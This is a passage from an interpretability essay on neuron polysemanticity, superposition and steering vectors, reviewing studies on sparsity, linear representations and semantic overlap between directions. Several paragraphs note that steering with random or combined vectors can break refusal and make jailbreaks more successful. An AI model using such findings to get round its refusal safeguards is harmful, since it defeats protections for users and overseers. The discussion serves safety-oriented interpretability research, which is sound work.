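Many of the odd combinations seem to develop gradually during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step was small, although the first and last features look unrelated. If most shared neurons arise this way, they are evidence that related features share structure, not that unrelated ones do.

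The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis. The percentages may also depend on the text used for testing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on unusual inputs, including jailbreaks and malicious prompts. Harmful content is rare in ordinary text, so an audit could easily miss a neuron's harmful use. The unexplained 2 to 4% would also be a large number of poles, about 18,000 to 35,000 of the 884,736 in Qwen3-8B.

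*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs (experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A mode is a group of contexts in which a neuron does the same thing, and most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether that neuron would fire on a passage, in a test against random text.

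Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A rare mode has little effect on average error, but a harmful one could still matter a great deal for safety.

### What a neuron contributes

A neuron can look polysemantic because unrelated inputs activate it, even if it always has the same effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

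Their main example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John", both for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to both hacking and scripture, but its effect on the output is the same in each case.

Deleting this neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools would also remove some of the support for the Bible answer. The neuron performs the same function in both cases, so the overlap does not require superposition, and making the model wider would not necessarily remove it.

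Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. If dangerous facts work the same way, removing one would involve neurons that also support harmless facts about similar things. This again suggests that the overlaps come from related or shared knowledge more than from crowding. The 1% figure is weaker evidence against crowding in directions, because it measures what one neuron adds, not how different neurons' contributions overlap.

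### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study let each model's prediction error rise by the same 2.9% and counted the neurons the model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

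| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, which is active on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

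The router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of tokens, the expert's neurons have few chances to respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

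This is all compatible with the claim that 90% of poles have one main function. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, each with a clear function. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs and plans a separate study of what they do. However, the result makes neurons with clear functions less useful in practice, because a full account of one token could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

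### Clean neurons can write overlapping directions

Refusal directions and most steering vectors are in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. According to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that records the effects of pushing single neurons, Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 12,288 MLP neurons, or 442,368 neurons. Each has a fixed output vector that it adds to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of these vectors can be at right angles to one another, and even a single layer has three times that many neurons.

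The overlap this forces on them is small, however. For *N* vectors in *d* dimensions, the average squared cosine between two different vectors must be at least

(*N* − *d*) / (*d* (*N* − 1))

For Qwen3-8B, this squared cosine is about 0.00024, which gives a typical cosine of 0.016, the same as for random directions. Ablating one such direction would remove about 0.02% of a feature along another. Some overlap would be unavoidable even if every neuron were perfectly clean, but the limited number of neurons cannot explain a cosine of 0.3.

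This overlap also doesn't prove that the residual stream is in superposition, which requires more recoverable features than dimensions. Many neurons could write the same feature in different contexts. For example, several neurons might write the same feature for "John". Others could write combinations, such as a vector for "Paris" made from features for cities, capitals and France. But if more than one neuron in 108 wrote its own independent feature, the model would have more features than dimensions. This seems quite likely if most neurons have separate functions.

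Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Qwen3 model in the table needs 187,000 neurons. If they all added vectors of equal length in unrelated directions in the model's 5,120 dimensions, their combined noise in the readout along any one neuron's direction would typically be √(187,000/5,120), or about six times that neuron's own contribution. The model could hardly read any neuron's contribution through that much noise. Most contributions must therefore be much weaker than the strongest ones, or many neurons must write in related directions that reinforce each other, which would produce large overlaps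 that have a purpose.

Some interference may also have no visible effect in normal use. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfectly separated features would still have to communicate through the narrow residual stream, which can create strong connections between features that never interact on ordinary text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic had already found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens because the features they link were never active together. Steering can activate features in texts where they would normally be absent, so it might activate such connections too. That would help explain why harmless or random vectors sometimes break refusal, though no one seems to have tested this.

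The output vectors of clean neurons are still useful for steering. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that vectors from suitably chosen neurons work about as well as trained methods. But a neuron with one function may still have a vector with several effects. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and down and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model answered as someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed up. Some of these neurons may have functions related to the persona, and the pushes were strong, often larger than the activation itself. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on the neuron.

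### One vector, four tasks

The dispute over neurons does not settle whether directions correspond to features at all. The linear representation hypothesis is that they do. It implies that adding more of a direction strengthens its feature, and that adding two directions produces both features. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes an experiment against each implication.

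In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single direction that steers a model towards one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on the steering strength. At each of four strengths, the model did one task and not the others. In the second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

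Overlap between features cannot produce the first result by itself. Leakage grows in proportion to steering strength, so a vector that overlaps with four features should strengthen all four together. Later layers must respond nonlinearly to steering strength.

This does not require unusual machinery. Let *z* be the readout along the vector, and suppose that three neurons, which replace negative values with zero (ReLU), combine to compute

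ReLU(*z* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*z* − 2) + ReLU(*z* − 3)

The result is zero when *z* is below 1, rises to 1 when *z* is 2, and returns to zero from 3 upwards. A task controlled by this number would appear only at intermediate strengths. Adding vectors can have unexpected effects for a similar reason. If each of two vectors gives a neuron an input of 1, and the neuron's threshold is 1.5, the neuron responds only when both are present.

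One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. An optimiser found each one by searching thousands of dimensions for strange effects, and the model may never produce anything like it on ordinary text. A difference-in-means vector, or one from a sparse autoencoder, might behave more simply.

Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. Averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and vectors learned by gradient descent tend to steer better and degrade the text less. Hewitt accepts that naturalness may have a good definition, but asks anyone who relies on one to state it and show that it excludes the counterexamples.

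That answer is only partly convincing. How well a vector steers does not establish whether the model uses it, and Hewitt's experiments show what is possible but not how often it happens. Hewitt acknowledges that some directions may be truly linear. However, ordinary vectors have some of the same problems. In Li and Kasneci's experiments, steering Llama in either direction along the same vector made a jailbreak more successful, which a simple linear account would not predict.

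Evidence also suggests that ordinary steering vectors often don't match single features. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla computed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B with four methods and broke them down into sparse autoencoder latents. The latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The sparse autoencoders could be causing the mismatch as well as the vectors, since they miss or mix many features.

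It may be possible to test whether Hewitt's vectors resemble the model's own features. Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim have introduced a method that perturbs activations along a candidate direction and appears to distinguish feature directions from others. If Hewitt's vectors don't behave like feature directions under this method, the experiments mainly illustrate how a researcher's vector can combine several effects that the model represents separately.

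Of the four kinds of sharing, Hewitt's results therefore best support a mixed vector. They provide little evidence about crowding, because the effects do not add up as overlapping features should. For developers, the results mean that a vector tested at one strength may have quite different effects at another, and that combining two individually safe vectors may be unsafe.

### Overlaps that follow meaning

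The best evidence about the source of large overlaps comes from comparing them with human judgements. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. They built a direction for each of 28 scales from the vectors that models look up for each token. To do this, they subtracted one word's vector from its opposite's and averaged the differences over ten such pairs.

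In Gemma 3 12B, many pairs of these directions had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, about 6 to 19 times the typical value for random directions in a model of that width. When people in the survey tended to rate words similarly on two scales, the model's directions for those scales tended to be close, with a correlation of 0.76. The Llama and Qwen families showed similar though somewhat weaker patterns. Arbitrary crowding would not make the same directions overlap in separately trained models, or make those overlaps match human ratings.

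*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) found the same structure beyond the token vectors the model starts from, in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer. The paper used 32 scales, each with its own direction. If all 32 directions were at right angles, any three would account for 9.4% of the variation among them. The leading three components accounted for more than 45% in Llama 3.2 3B and more than 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model has 8,192 dimensions, so a lack of room for 32 directions can't explain the overlap.

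The overlaps also affected behaviour. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered only the tokens of the word that the model was rating. For example, they could push a word towards "beautiful" and measure whether the model became more likely to call it soft. Across pairs of scales, the side effect was larger when the cosine similarity was higher. Cosine similarity did much better here than in Ong and colleagues' study, probably because rating a word is closer to reading off a direction than writing a whole answer is. The side effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but so were the intended effects, so this does not show that its features are more separate.

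Some of the overlap could come from the way the researchers built their directions. "Beautiful" and "kind" are both words of praise, so both directions may contain a general feature for goodness. Suppose the model's features for beauty, kindness and goodness are at right angles, and each measured direction combines one unit of its own feature with half a unit of goodness. The cosine between the two measured directions is then 0.5² / (1 + 0.5²), or 0.2, even though the model's features don't overlap.

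But when Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline took out the shared part using whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between directions across the vocabulary, the average match with human ratings fell by about 20%. The shared part evidently carries some of what people mean by these words. It is therefore not a by-product of limited space, whether one calls it an overlap between related features or a third feature that both concepts use.

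This does not rule out superposition, because Prieto and colleagues showed that features that occur together can end up with similar directions even when a network has to compress them. Superposition and meaning can therefore both shape the same overlap. The surveys count against the narrower idea that large overlaps arise mainly because the network has too few dimensions to keep unrelated features apart.

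The scales describe ordinary words, and neither study measured directions for dangerous knowledge or refusal. Researchers could apply the same method to those directions by asking people how closely topics such as bomb-making, quarrying and embroidery are related, then comparing the answers with the cosines between the topics' directions in several separately trained models. If bomb-making were close to quarrying in every model, the likely cause would be shared meaning. If it were close to embroidery in one model and to some equally unrelated topic in the next, the likely cause would be crowding.
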